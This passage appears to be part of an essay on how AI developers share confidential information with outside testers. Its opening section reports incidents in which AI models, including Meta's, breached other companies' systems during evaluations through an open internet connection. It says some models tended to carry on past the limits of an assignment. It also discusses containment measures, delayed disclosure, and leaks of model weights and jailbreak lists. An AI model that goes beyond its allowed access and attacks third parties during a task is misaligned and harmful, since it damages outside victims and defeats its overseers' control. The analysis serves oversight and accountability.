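Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its AI models had breached another company during testing. CBS News counted this as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company's systems (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta said its model could reach the internet because its evaluation partner had made a mistake (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). That may well be true, but Meta had an obvious interest in blaming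 its partner. A developer that hands over a model capable of hacking could also check the test environment itself or insist that someone else does.

These incidents give developers little reason to tell outside testers less. Nobody at Irregular is reported to have misused confidential information. The models did the damage, and they would have done the same if Irregular had known only how to send them instructions, because the connection would still have been open. Blocking outgoing traffic, watching the tests as they ran and stopping them at the first sign of a real target might have prevented or limited the breaches.

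Telling the testers more could even have helped. A tester who knew that a model tended to carry on past the limits of an assignment would have had a strong reason to check every connection before starting. It isn't clear whether any of the four companies had noticed such a tendency, or what they had told Irregular.

Irregular says it told the four companies about the problem in late July. They disclosed it separately, Google last, in September. Other testing firms with similar set-ups could have used a full account in July to check their own systems. It would have been of little use to a hacker once Irregular had closed the connection, provided that the companies left out the victims' names and any security holes the victims hadn't yet fixed. Security therefore justifies withholding some details for a while, but it doesn't explain well why the public had to wait weeks to learn that the incidents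 had a common cause. The companies may have needed time to search their records, or their lawyers may have advised them to say as little as possible. An early warning would have benefited all of them, but no company stood to gain much by being the first to say that its rivals had the same problem.

### Leaks and refusals that nobody reports

All these cases became public because something went wrong or somebody famous complained. Newspapers don't cover a tester who reads a confidential file, finds a fault and keeps quiet about the rest. The worked example assumed a 5% chance that a list of weaknesses would leak, and these cases can't replace that guess with a real figure because they don't show how many outsiders companies have trusted with sensitive material. A handful of leaks would be alarming among 30 outsiders but rather reassuring among 30,000.

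Some leaks also go unnoticed. The person who posted LLaMA's weights and the artists who opened up Sora wanted others to have access to the models. Someone who sold a list of unfixed jailbreaks to criminals would want to keep the sale secret, and the company might notice only that attacks on its model succeeded more often. No tester is publicly known to have leaked such a list, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, particularly since few testers have ever received one.

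Refusals are even harder to count. Kasparov could publish his complaint in *Time*, but a graduate student whose email gets no answer has nothing to publish, and the company may not record that it never replied. Developers could supply much of the missing evidence, without revealing any weakness, by publishing each year how many outsiders asked for confidential information, how many received it, and how many broke the terms.
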